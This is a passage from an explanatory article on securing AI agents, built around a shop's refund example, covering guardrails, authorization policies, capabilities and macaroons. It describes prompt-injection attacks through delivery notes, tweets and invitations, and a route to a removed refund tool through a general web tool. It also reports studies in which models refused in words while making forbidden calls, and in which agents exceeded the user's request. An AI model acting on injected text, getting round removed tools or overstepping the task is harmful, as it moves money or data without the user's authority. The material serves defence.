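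Three language models were also tested on 54 attack tasks each. When the tool list was filtered, the share of tasks in which the model proposed unsafe calls fell from 50 to 44 percent for one model, from 89 to 59 percent for another and from 93 to 70 percent for the third. The system still accepted some unsafe calls until a check on each call was added.

In the full system, where the models also wrote the certificates, the gateway executed no unsafe action across 198 attack or ambiguous trials, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which would then wait for a reviewer. In 24 of those drafts, the request went beyond what the user asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. On a separate set of requests, the models identified the right kind of action in 73 to 85 percent of cases, but the exact objects in only 18 to 58 percent.

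The absence of unsafe executions is also less impressive because the system completed so little ordinary work that it had few chances to do harm. In 108 harmless trials, it completed no task without review and produced 36 drafts. Most of the other trials failed because the model's call was malformed. Zhu and Wang did not run the same models without certificates, so the experiment can't show how much the certificates contributed. The three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next 80B, are also well behind the best available in late 2026, and stronger ones might extract amounts and order numbers more reliably.

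When Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded trials with stricter rules for handling the certificates' limits, all 40 unsafe drafts disappeared, but the useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They devised the rules after seeing the failures, so the rules may work less well on new cases.

### Removing the refund tool

Hiding a tool from the model doesn't make the tool's action impossible. In the simplest case, the model calls the hidden tool by name. It may have seen `issue_refund` earlier in the conversation, or an injected note may give the tool's name and parameters. A harness that looks up the function without checking that the name is on the current list will run it. Zhu and Wang's gateway refuses such calls because it checks the certificate again when the call arrives.

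The action may also be available through another tool. In this variation of Lena's case, the shop removes `issue_refund` completely, including the function behind it. It leaves the agent a general tool named `web_request`, which looks up parcels on the carrier's website but can send a request to any address. Lena asks for her 80 euros, and the model produces this:

```json
{
  "name": "web_request",
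  "arguments": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "(the payment provider's refund address)",
    "body": { "order_id": "4471", "amount": 80, "currency": "EUR" }
  }
}
```

Lena may get her refund even though no refund tool appears in this exchange. If the harness automatically adds the shop's API key to requests for the payment provider, or if the model can read the key in a configuration file and copy it into the request, the provider receives a valid instruction and pays. Otherwise, the provider rejects the request. A tool that runs code or shell commands allows the same workaround and many others.

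Zhu and Wang's guarantees assume complete mediation, meaning that all of the agent's access to data and actions passes through the gateway. A web tool outside the gateway breaks that assumption. Putting the tool behind the gateway helps only if the gateway can determine what a request will do. When it can't, their rule is to refuse the call or ask the user for clarification, which could block harmless parcel lookups as well as the refund.

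More simply, the shop can replace `web_request` with a tool that takes a parcel number and contacts only the carrier, and keep the payment key where only the tool that needs it can use it. If the agent needs general web access, the shop can block the payment provider's address at the network level, so a request to it fails whichever tool the model chooses.

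## Guardrails: whether the content or behaviour looks unsafe

Blocking a network address removes one way to reach the payment provider, but the agent can still do harm with its remaining tools. A delivery note may contain an injected instruction, and a reply to Lena may contain another customer's address. A guardrail checks a piece of text, a proposed tool call or the record of a whole session for problems like these, and returns a risk score or a label such as "unsafe". The software around it then blocks the item, edits it or lets it pass.

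### What a guardrail receives

| Type | What it checks | In Lena's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's message | Her complaint about the grinder |
| Filter on tool results | Data from a tool, before it reaches the model | The order record and its delivery note |
| Check on a proposed call | The tool's name and arguments, before the harness runs it | `issue_refund` for 80 euros on order 4471 |
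| Output filter | The model's reply, before it reaches the user | The sentence telling her the money is on its way |

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which describes the company's NeMo Guardrails library, has similar categories and adds "dialog rails", which keep a conversation within set limits. NVIDIA says input and output filters are the most common types. Neither is enough for an agent that moves money. An output filter receives the sentence for Lena only after the payment provider has paid her.

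In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a tool guardrail runs before and after each call to a function the developer has defined. It can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message instead, or stop the whole run. According to OpenAI's documentation, tool guardrails don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools, the built-in shell and computer tools, or handoffs to another agent. Output guardrails run only on the last agent in a workflow. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* lists human approval as a separate control, for actions with side effects such as cancellations.

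When a guardrail reports no problem, its check may also have run too late or not at all. OpenAI's input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, as the security vendor Arcjet points out, so the agent may start work before a guardrail detects a problem. Developers can make the agent wait for the check, but this slows the reply. By default, a separate OpenAI guardrails library treats a check that crashes, for example because of an invalid model name, as having found nothing. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", and developers who want an error instead must turn on a stricter setting.

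### Pattern rules and learned classifiers

A pattern rule checks for fixed features, such as a card number in a reply or the words "skip approval" in an argument. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but a small change of wording can defeat it.

A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. The classifier in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) rates a user's request and an assistant's response as safe or unsafe and lists the categories of harm that apply. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that returns a continuous risk score, so an operator can choose how strict to be. One prompt in that paper instructs a moderating model to answer only `ALLOW` or `REFUSE`. Authorization systems use nearly the same words for a different decision, so a log entry of "ALLOW" is hard to interpret unless it names the check that produced it.

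Most classifiers of this kind were trained on text and transfer poorly to tool calls. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared text classifiers with guards built for agents, including its own. It used a test from *ToolSafe* (2026), which also introduced TS-Guard, a guard that checks each call before it runs. Half of the test comes from everyday tasks such as email and banking, some with injected instructions, and the rest from openly malicious tasks. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of unsafe calls a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

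| Guard | Built for | Everyday tasks | Openly malicious tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| ProGuard | Text | 9.6 | 82.4 |
| TS-Guard | Agents | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| StepGuard | Agents | 93.0 | 75.2 |

The text classifiers did slightly better than the agent guards when the request itself was malicious, but very badly otherwise. An injected payment looks much like any other payment and is wrong only because the user never asked for it. A guard can detect that only if it also receives the user's request and the earlier steps. StepGuard receives both, along with the list of available tools.

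### Refusing in words while making the call

A model's refusal does not replace checking its tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields such as medicine and finance. Each field had simulated tools, seven scenarios designed to make the model misuse protected data, and two legitimate requests. Fixed rules determined whether a call was forbidden, and text patterns determined whether the final reply was a refusal. The full experiment produced 17,420 usable runs.

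All six models sometimes made the forbidden call and then refused in the reply. In one run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, models both made the call and refused in 219 of about 4,500 runs. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 under a prompt that encouraged tool use, where 211 of its 266 refusals accompanied a forbidden call.

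Some of these cases may be less alarming than they sound. The model replies after making the calls, so it may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. The simulated tools also returned everything without any access check. In a real hospital, though, the query itself could be the violation, whatever the model wrote afterwards.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave 384 harmful requests to each of five open models, once as plain chat and twice with tools available. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary tool prompts. The versions with tools also named particular tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the changed wording. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the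 five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal mostly made the models call fewer tools, and most of the remaining calls were still unsafe.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) report counter-evidence in *RAIL Guard*, which tests a guardrail made by the company they work for. In 1,600 runs without a guardrail, models including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsafe calls 10.6 percent of the time, but in only one case did a model both refuse and make the unsafe call. They suggest that newer models may have improved, or that their scenarios were less subtle.

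Verma and colleagues also compared a check on the model's text with a check on the proposed call. The text check reduced unsafe calls to 8.1 percent and the call check to 7.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check did better, with 2.4 percent unsafe calls against 6.8 percent for the call check, because the model rarely made a call after refusing in text. The call check did better for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer therefore has to test the guardrail with the model it will protect.

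### Why a system prompt is weaker than a guardrail

The shop could write in the system prompt that the agent must never refund more than the price of the order. This is easy and often helps, but the model receives the limit as text, just as it would an injected note, and no separate component checks the outcome.

The effect of prompting also depends heavily on the wording and the model. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a paragraph about safety to the system prompt, the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call rose from 31 to 73 percent. A paragraph encouraging tool use lowered it to 16 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share stayed between 74 and 95 percent, largely because it often called no tools. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a safety prompt reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3.

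A guardrail can also be wrong, and an attacker's text may mislead a classifier as well as the agent, but the attacker then has to get past two components instead of one. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira added a guardrail that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted these calls about as often as without it, but the share of replies containing personal data fell, by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt.

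### Ten harmful calls among ten thousand

Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A guardrail catches 95 percent of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and on an average day they give this result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |

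The shop misses one harmful call every two days and gets about 200 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 22 concerns a harmful call. The guardrail classifies about 98 percent of all calls correctly, but one that never flags anything would classify about 99.9 percent correctly. The table above shows the same effect for Qwen3Guard, which scored zero on everyday tasks yet labelled about 71 percent of those calls correctly because most of them were safe.

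A false-alarm rate of 2 percent is plausible, since Verma and colleagues measured 2.2 percent for their check on calls. Other guards do much worse on harder tests. In results from Zheng and colleagues, TS-Guard flagged 5.6 percent of safe examples and missed 25.3 percent of unsafe ones. At the shop, those rates would mean about 560 false alarms a day and five misses every two days. Another guard, AgentDoG, caught nearly 99 percent of unsafe examples but flagged almost three-quarters of the safe ones, which would stop more than 7,000 harmless calls a day. Test sets contain more borderline cases than a shop's ordinary traffic, so the real rates would probably be lower.

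If the guardrail returns a score instead of a label, the shop can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more harmful calls. The shop also has to decide what to do with flagged calls. If it blocks them, about 200 legitimate requests fail each day. If an employee reviews them at two minutes each, the false alarms alone take about seven hours a day.

The calculation does not account for an attacker who retries harmful calls. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

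### A polite request for somebody else's refund

Misses are also uneven. In a test separate from the nine cases described earlier, Kodathala found that some requests get past a content classifier because their content is harmless. The test used eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, two of which placed the attack in retrieved documents. Fifteen models received each scenario five times, with dangerous tools available. The models that completed all eight scenarios never attempted the dangerous call in 38 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model.

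A content classifier applied to the same prompts flagged four of the eight attacks. Kodathala attributes this to the attacks being unauthorized actions phrased as ordinary requests. The authorization gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted. This follows from the set-up, because the policy reserved those tools for owners and the test treated the requester as a non-owner.

The explanation is more convincing than the measured detection rate, because detecting four out of eight prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16 and 84 percent. Kodathala cites Llama Guard for the classifier without giving a version, and built the attack set around failures that a gateway can stop.

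In this section's version of the refund example, Lena gave the coffee grinder to her brother Tom. Tom logs in to his own account, writes that the grinder from order 4471 arrived broken, and politely asks for the 80 euros back. Under the shop's rules, only the buyer can ask for a refund.

The input filter passes Tom's message, which is friendly and contains nothing suspicious, and the order record passes as well. The model then produces the same call it produced for Lena, with the same order, amount and currency, and the check on proposed calls passes it. The output filter passes the polite confirmation. All four guardrails have correctly classified what they checked, but the shop has refunded an order at the request of someone with no right to ask. The money goes to Lena's card without her knowledge, and Tom may have learned details of her order.

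A more accurate classifier wouldn't help if it received only the text and the call, because Lena's request and Tom's can be identical. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios built around this problem, set in an invented consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair have the same user prompt, document, tool and target, and differ only in one fact held by the surrounding software, such as what the user may do or whether the software has verified a document's author. The agent should act in one scenario and refuse in the other.

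Without that fact, the model receives the same input twice, so it can get both halves right only by chance. Ten models got both halves right in 5.8 percent of pairs. A content filter with the same input has the same problem, since any label it consistently returns will be wrong for one half. When the software supplied a list of the user's permissions and labelled the source of each document, the models got both halves right in 49 percent of pairs. That is still poor for a question the shop can settle by comparing the logged-in customer with the buyer in its database. Some products nevertheless let a classifier decide whether to allow an action, in place of a person.

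StepGuard, a guard built for agents, made the same mistake in a test case from Zheng and colleagues. A user asked an agent to find some code and submit it as coursework under a named student's identity. StepGuard classified this as safe because it detected no injected instruction, data leak or damage to a system. It is instructed to flag actions that exceed "the authorized scope", but its input does not include the user's identity or permissions. Violations of authorization or privacy made up 17.5 percent of the 268 unsafe examples it missed.

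### What permission rules leave out

The shop's permission rules may let the support agent write to any customer whose order it is handling, whether the message is an apology or a threat. Nobody can list every abusive sentence in advance, but a classifier can recognise many that it has never encountered. The text classifiers' high scores on openly malicious tasks suggest that they are useful for catching such messages.

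Guardrails can also catch some injected instructions that a permission check would let through. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority, so a check on that user's permissions may well succeed. In another case from Zheng and colleagues, a user asked an agent to read a tweet. The tweet contained an instruction to block several shopping and payment sites in a network security system, and the agent proposed that change. If the user is a network administrator, she may be authorized to make it. StepGuard flagged the call because she had asked only to read a tweet.

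Across two sets of simulated tasks with injected instructions, StepGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. The completion of harmless tasks fell much further on a third set, which tests openly harmful requests. It dropped from 70.9 to 52.8 percent, while the score for malicious actions dropped from 22.8 to 3.4. In separate tests, 44 percent of the guard's false alarms concerned harmless uses of sensitive tools, a category that would include Lena's original refund.

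A false alarm doesn't have to end the task, because the harness can send the model a message that the guardrail has blocked the call and let it propose another. In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, the models revised their plans 31 times after such feedback and never switched to a different unsafe call. Average task completion stayed at about 71 percent, roughly the same as without a guardrail.

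## Authorization: whether this caller may do this now

Every guardrail passed Tom's polite request for Lena's money because none of them compared the customer with the buyer. Authorization makes that comparison. Surapani and colleagues give the decision seven inputs. For Lena's original refund, they would look like this:

| Input | In Lena's refund | Where the shop gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Lena, the shop, the support agent | The token from the login server |
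| Operation | Create a refund | The tool call |
| Object | Order 4471 | The tool call |
| Arguments | 80 euros | The tool call |
| Delegated scope | Refunds on the customer's own orders | The token and the shop's policy |
| Time and session | Delivered last Tuesday, no earlier refund | The server's clock and the order database |
| Origin of the content | Lena's own message led to the call | The harness's record of the conversation |

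The model supplies only the operation, the object and the arguments. Everything else the authorization check uses must come from sources that neither the model nor the chat can change, because otherwise the model could influence the decision on its own request. For agents, the check also needs the origin of the content, which ordinary applications rarely need. A call for 80 euros looks the same whether Lena asked for it or the model followed text in a delivery note, so the system must record which text led to the call if it is to treat the two cases differently.

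Authorization can allow the call, deny it, or allow it on a condition, such as a supervisor's approval or a lower amount.

### Deciding and enforcing

The policy decision point computes the result. It can run on a different machine from the enforcement point, so the shop can keep its refund rules in one service that the harness, the gateway and the refund server all consult. If that service is down, a system that fails closed refuses the call, and one that fails open lets it through.

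Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the enforcement point. A trade-off between the harness and the service recurs throughout the comparison, because checks that are harder to bypass have access to less of the conversation. For example, the refund server can look up who bought order 4471, but the request doesn't show that Lena wrote "I'd rather have a replacement". Surapani and colleagues recommend checking in several places, which takes more time and requires keeping several sets of rules consistent.

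### Four ways to write a permission

Access-control research offers four main models for the rules themselves.

| Model | Permission depends on | A rule for the refund | Weakness with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | The caller's job | Support agents may issue refunds | Covers every customer's orders |
| Attribute | Facts about the caller, the object and the circumstances | A refund must come within 30 days of delivery | Only as good as the source of each fact |
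| Relationship | A link between the caller and the object | Customers may get refunds only on orders they placed | Can't express whether a series of calls fits the task |
| Capability | Possession of an unforgeable reference | Whoever holds this reference may refund up to 80 euros on order 4471 | Still too broad if the reference covers a whole payment account |

Surapani and colleagues identify these weaknesses and conclude that agents need a mixture. Attributes need particular care. If a rule depends on the purpose of a call and the model reports that purpose itself, the rule relies on the program it is supposed to restrain.

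The policy below combines the first three models for the shop. It denies by default, so a call fails unless a rule allows it.

```
DEFAULT: deny

RULE for issue_refund(order_id, amount, currency)

allow only if every line is true:
    the token is valid, unexpired and meant for the refund server
    token.scope includes "refunds:create"
    token.actor has the role "support agent"             (role)
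    order = the database record for order_id, and it exists
    order.buyer = token.subject                          (relationship)
    now <= order.delivered + 30 days                     (attribute)
    currency = order.currency
    0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded            (attribute)
    order_id came from the customer, not a tool result   (origin)

condition:
    if amount > 100, hold the call until a supervisor accepts it

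if a fact is missing or a lookup fails: deny
```

Lena's refund meets every condition, and 80 euros is below the amount that needs a supervisor. Her mistyped request for Jonas's order fails because she isn't the buyer, and Tom's request for her order fails for the same reason. A request for 800 euros fails because it exceeds what she paid. If a colleague refunded her by phone an hour ago and recorded it, `order.refunded` is already 80 and nothing remains to refund. A call to `change_payout_account` fails because no rule covers it.

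### The confused deputy

The line that compares the buyer with the token's subject guards against the confused deputy problem, in which a program with many rights uses them on behalf of someone with few. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the operators gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named `(SYSX)BILL`.

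A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the necessary licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to write there. It can't refuse all of SYSX either, since some users have legitimate access to it. Banning only `(SYSX)BILL` leaves other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong only when the operators added the licence.

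Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, but no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between them. That would have blocked the attack, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and programs needed authority over things other than files. Hardy preferred a capability. The user would pass the compiler a reference that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A user without access to the billing file would have no such reference to pass. Lecture slides from UT Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show a modern version in which a small launcher program opens the debug file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

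The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro define in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A program with ambient authority names a file without choosing which of its rights to use, and the request succeeds if any of them is sufficient. Likewise, when the harness names an order, the refund server pays because the shop's `support-bot` account may refund any order.

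### Prompt injection with valid credentials

In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the agent acts on with its own authority, just as the compiler in Hardy's story used its own authority on a file name the user supplied. Suppose a delivery note contains an instruction to refund a different order, and the harness calls the refund server as `support-bot`. The credential is genuine and the account has permission, so the server has no grounds to reject the call.

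Surapani and colleagues point out three differences from the compiler. A model's choices are probabilistic, so the same note may work on one run and fail on the next. Several parties each hold part of the authority. The attacker never makes a request to the system, because the attacker's text arrives inside a document that the agent had permission to read.

In one example attack, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise her week, and an invitation contains a line asking for her salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant proposes a call to the personnel system and then an email. The system denies both because the user delegated only reading the calendar, and the request for her salary came from untrusted text. It can do this without recognising the line as malicious, whereas a guardrail would have to recognise it.

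The result depends on where the check runs. A check at the email service receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside mail or allow this message. A check in the harness can trace the request to an invitation if the harness records its origin, but it can't stop a sub-agent that reaches the email service by another route.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) counts a violation only when an unauthorized call reaches the real tool. A model may therefore read an injected instruction, and even be influenced by it, without breaching authorization. The definition also rules out inferring authority from repetition, so an account number that came from an attacker's text has no more authority after appearing five times in the conversation than after appearing once.

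An attacker may also change only a value in a tool call that the agent has good reason to make. *ToolFence* (2026) describes such attacks, which can occur when an agent reads a file and then calls a payment tool. A rule that only permits the payment tool would let the altered payment through. *ToolFence* therefore ties parameters to the sources they may come from and checks the actual value before the call goes out. It still accepts some values from tools, since a bill is often the only place where the right amount appears. Deciding which outside values to accept remains the difficult part.

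### What a scope leaves out

A scope such as `files.read` lets an application read a user's files. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise three invoices for her manager. A token with this scope lets the agent read those invoices, but also the payroll folder. The token doesn't record the task, so the agent can use it to read files for any other purpose. It doesn't specify a recipient either, so if the agent also holds a scope for sending email, it can send what it read to anyone. The token usually expires after a set time, regardless of whether or when the agent finishes the summary.

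The standard for rich authorization requests, from 2023, lets an application ask for something more exact. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant, which an ordinary scope can't express. The application sends a structured object in place of a scope name. The shop could define one for refunds:

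```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "order-4471",
  "amount": { "currency": "EUR", "maximum": "80.00" }
}
```

The authorization server can show these details to Lena, ask for her consent and attach them to the token. It must reject any unknown type or field. The refund server can then compare each call with the order number and limit attached to the token.

Developers still have to write these objects with care, because by default an object requests every combination of the values in its common fields. One that lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as data, asks for all four combinations. An application that wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects. And because every service defines its own fields, there is no standard way to tell whether one request asks for more than another. The shop could add a field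 stating the purpose of the request, but the refund server couldn't use it to check whether Lena's grinder was really broken.

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without asking the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, build it from HMAC, a function that computes a short digest of a message with a secret key. Nobody can produce the right digest without the key, and the digest doesn't reveal the key. For Lena's refund, the chain could look like this:

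```
s0 = HMAC(server's secret key, token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 4471")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 80 EUR")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 18:00 today")
```

Each restriction is a "caveat", and each digest is the key for the next one. A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last digest. If the harness holds the token that ends in `s1`, it can compute `s2` and `s3` itself and pass a sub-agent the narrower token. The sub-agent can add another caveat, but to remove the time limit it would need `s2`, which it can't compute from `s3`. The refund server has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain, compare the last digest and then check that the request satisfies every caveat.

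A caveat can also require proof from a third party, for instance that a fraud-detection service has cleared the request. Macaroons are still bearer credentials, so a thief can use a stolen one within its limits unless a caveat ties it to its owner. Only the service with the secret key can verify them. Birgisson and colleagues claim only that macaroons are more efficient and easier to adopt than older systems based on public-key certificates.

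A caveat also helps only if the server can test it, which is easy for "amount <= 80 EUR" but hard for "only for what the customer asked". This macaroon would also permit repeated refunds of 80 euros unless the server counts them.

### A check before every call

Uchibeke proposed a complete system of this kind in March 2026, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and up to what limits, such as 5,000 dollars for each payment. The hook in the harness sends each proposed call to a policy engine, which takes these steps:

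1. Deny the call if the passport is not active.
2. Deny it if the passport doesn't list this kind of action.
3. Deny it if no policy exists for the action.
4. Deny it if nobody has verified the agent's owner as thoroughly as the policy requires.
5. Test the arguments against each rule, and deny the call if one forbids it.
6. Escalate the call to a person if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

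The engine signs a record of every decision. It uses no model, so the same inputs always produce the same result. In 1,000 test requests to the cloud version, a decision took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network latency from the client. When the paper appeared, the software did not yet include the escalation step, so developers had to build it themselves.

Uchibeke tested the idea with a public game in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. By March 2026, the game had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 policy decisions. The main comparison is between the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost everything, and the hardest, which carried a $5,000 prize.

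| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Policy decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Share of decisions that denied the call | 1% | 100% |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

The successes slightly outnumber the decisions in the permissive column because seven of them came before the policy engine was fully connected.

The game shows that persuading a model doesn't get a transfer past a policy that forbids it, but it is weak evidence of how well such policies work. Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", and an agent that may do nothing will never make an unauthorized transfer. Another passage describes the policy as permitting transfers to listed recipients within limits, which would be a more interesting test. But the engine denied every call at that level, and the paper reports no legitimate transfers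 that the policy allowed, so we don't know how much legitimate work it would block. Players also chose their own level.

### An authorization problem or an alignment problem

Agents are able to do many things that they ought not to do, and the paper opens by calling this "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Alignment here means training a model so that it tends to behave as its developers intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

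1. Agents act through tool calls, which move money, run code and send messages.
2. At present, the model itself or improvised checks in the application decide whether a call runs.
3. Training makes bad calls less likely but guarantees nothing about any single call, and injected text can override it.
4. Evaluation after the fact comes too late, and a sandbox limits damage but can't apply business rules such as a spending limit.
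5. A fixed policy outside the model can apply such rules to every call, however persuasive the conversation was.
6. Earlier technology had similar gaps. Web services, for example, lacked a standard way to delegate access before OAuth.
7. The missing piece is therefore authorization.

The third and fifth premises are the best supported. In the game's permissive level, the model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts, so its training had some effect, but not enough to protect a bank. Surapani and colleagues add that training optimises a model for a measurable stand-in for what its developers want, and models sometimes satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose, which is another reason to put the final check outside the model.

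The premises show that a permission needs enforcement outside the model. They don't show that alignment is beside the point, because a policy can't forbid in advance everything an agent shouldn't do. Uchibeke accepts this limit, so the slogan overstates the paper's position. The paper excludes harmful side effects of permitted actions from what the system defends against, and it counts alignment among the four layers that a production system needs.

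### Permitted calls that exceed the task

In this variation of the example, Lena's grinder is broken and she asks only whether she could get a refund. Everything else is as before. She would prefer a new grinder if the shop has one, but the agent issues the refund at once. The policy allows the call because the order is hers, the amount is right and the 30 days have not passed, even though she didn't request a refund.

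*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do more than their users ask. Its 720 tasks cover eight fields, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. For every task, the paper identifies the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the user's literal words. For example, a request to check a balance needs one call, so an agent that also fetches the transaction history has done more than the user asked.

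All seven models called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 to 2.39 times the minimum, with an average of about 0.7 extra calls per task. The wording of the request mattered most. Precise requests produced almost no extra calls, while vague ones led to 2.7 times the necessary number. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, but it also left out the largest number of needed tools.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple decision model. Let `m` be the cost of missing a tool that the task needs, and `u` the cost of calling an unnecessary one. An agent that minimises its expected cost calls a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it is above this threshold:

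```
threshold = u / (m + u)
```

If failing to call a needed tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the threshold is 0.1, and the agent calls any tool with more than a one-in-ten chance of being useful. This is offered as an interpretation, without any claim that models compute the threshold.

The standard is strict because many users would welcome some of the extra information, but human raters judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral. The models came from four Chinese model families, so the figures may not apply to others. The experiment also imposed no outside permission limit, so it measures what agents tend to do, not what an authorization system would allow.

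One result favours authorization. When the prompt listed exactly the tools that a task needed, the excess fell sharply and the models completed as much as before. But those lists came from the study's own answer key. In practice, a person or a program has to infer from Lena's message that she wants information and not money. Zhu and Wang's intent certificates try to do this with a language model, but the model often got the exact objects wrong. A policy engine can reliably enforce the limits of a task, but setting those limits requires understanding what the user meant.

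### Harm spread over several permitted calls

Suppose Lena does want her money back, and the agent also has a `send_replacement` tool. The tool's rule requires a broken product, a genuine buyer and a grinder in stock. The agent refunds the 80 euros and sends a new grinder. Each call satisfies its own rule, but the shop meant to offer only one of these.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations, which can be identified from the proposed call and its arguments, from cumulative ones, which can be identified only by considering earlier events as well. Uchibeke's first version evaluates each call independently, so, as the paper acknowledges, many small transfers could together exceed a total limit. A draft of the next version keeps running totals for each agent.

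Surapani and colleagues treat a related problem, in which an agent combines information from several permitted sources. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that no single source discloses. Limits on such combinations are one of the seven requirements they propose for agent authorization:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attributability | A verified chain of principals stands behind every call |
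| Explicit delegation | The permission names its actions, objects, recipients, period and purpose |
| Attenuation | No agent passes on more authority than it received |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn from all its calls together |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, and somebody can revoke it earlier |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent check can stop or change each call |
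| Tamper-resistant audit | Reliable records connect each action to a person |

The review rated ten families of mechanisms, from OAuth to sandboxes, against the list of requirements. Eight families provided no aggregation bounds, and the other two, information-flow control and provenance tokens, provided them only in part. Every other requirement had substantial coverage from at least one family. Three example configurations, including MCP with OAuth and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, had no aggregation bounds. Two of the review's authors assigned the ratings, which describe only the literature they had collected up to mid-2026.

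A monitor that keeps state between calls can catch some cumulative violations. *Agenra* (2026) describes one that enforces quotas. The shop could set a quota of one remedy per order, counting both refunds and replacements, and the second call would fail. An attempt uses up the quota even if the tool then fails or its outcome is unknown. That prevents double payment, but if the refund fails, Lena gets neither the money nor the grinder until somebody intervenes. The monitor's formal guarantees hold only if calls arrive one at a time and the application has described every tool's effects correctly.

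Other harm cannot be detected even from a complete record of one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free but not why she is busy. Her free slots could be identical in two different weeks, yet the assistant offers Tuesday in the week when a busy slot is a team meeting and Thursday in the week when that slot is a confidential job interview. Each offer discloses only a free slot, but someone who knows the pattern can infer the interview from the Thursday offer.

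The rule that the assistant breaks is a condition on pairs of runs:

```
if   two runs have the same task
and  the same free and busy slots
then they must disclose the same thing
```

A monitor that receives one run at a time can't enforce this condition without false alarms. Any single run satisfies the condition when compared with itself, so every run is compliant on its own, and a monitor that never flags a compliant run never flags anything. The monitor could block every message after the assistant has read a private calendar entry, but this would also stop harmless scheduling. Comparing runs avoids this problem, but an assistant that picks slots at random also makes different offers without leaking anything, so telling a leak from random choice takes many runs and a statistical test.

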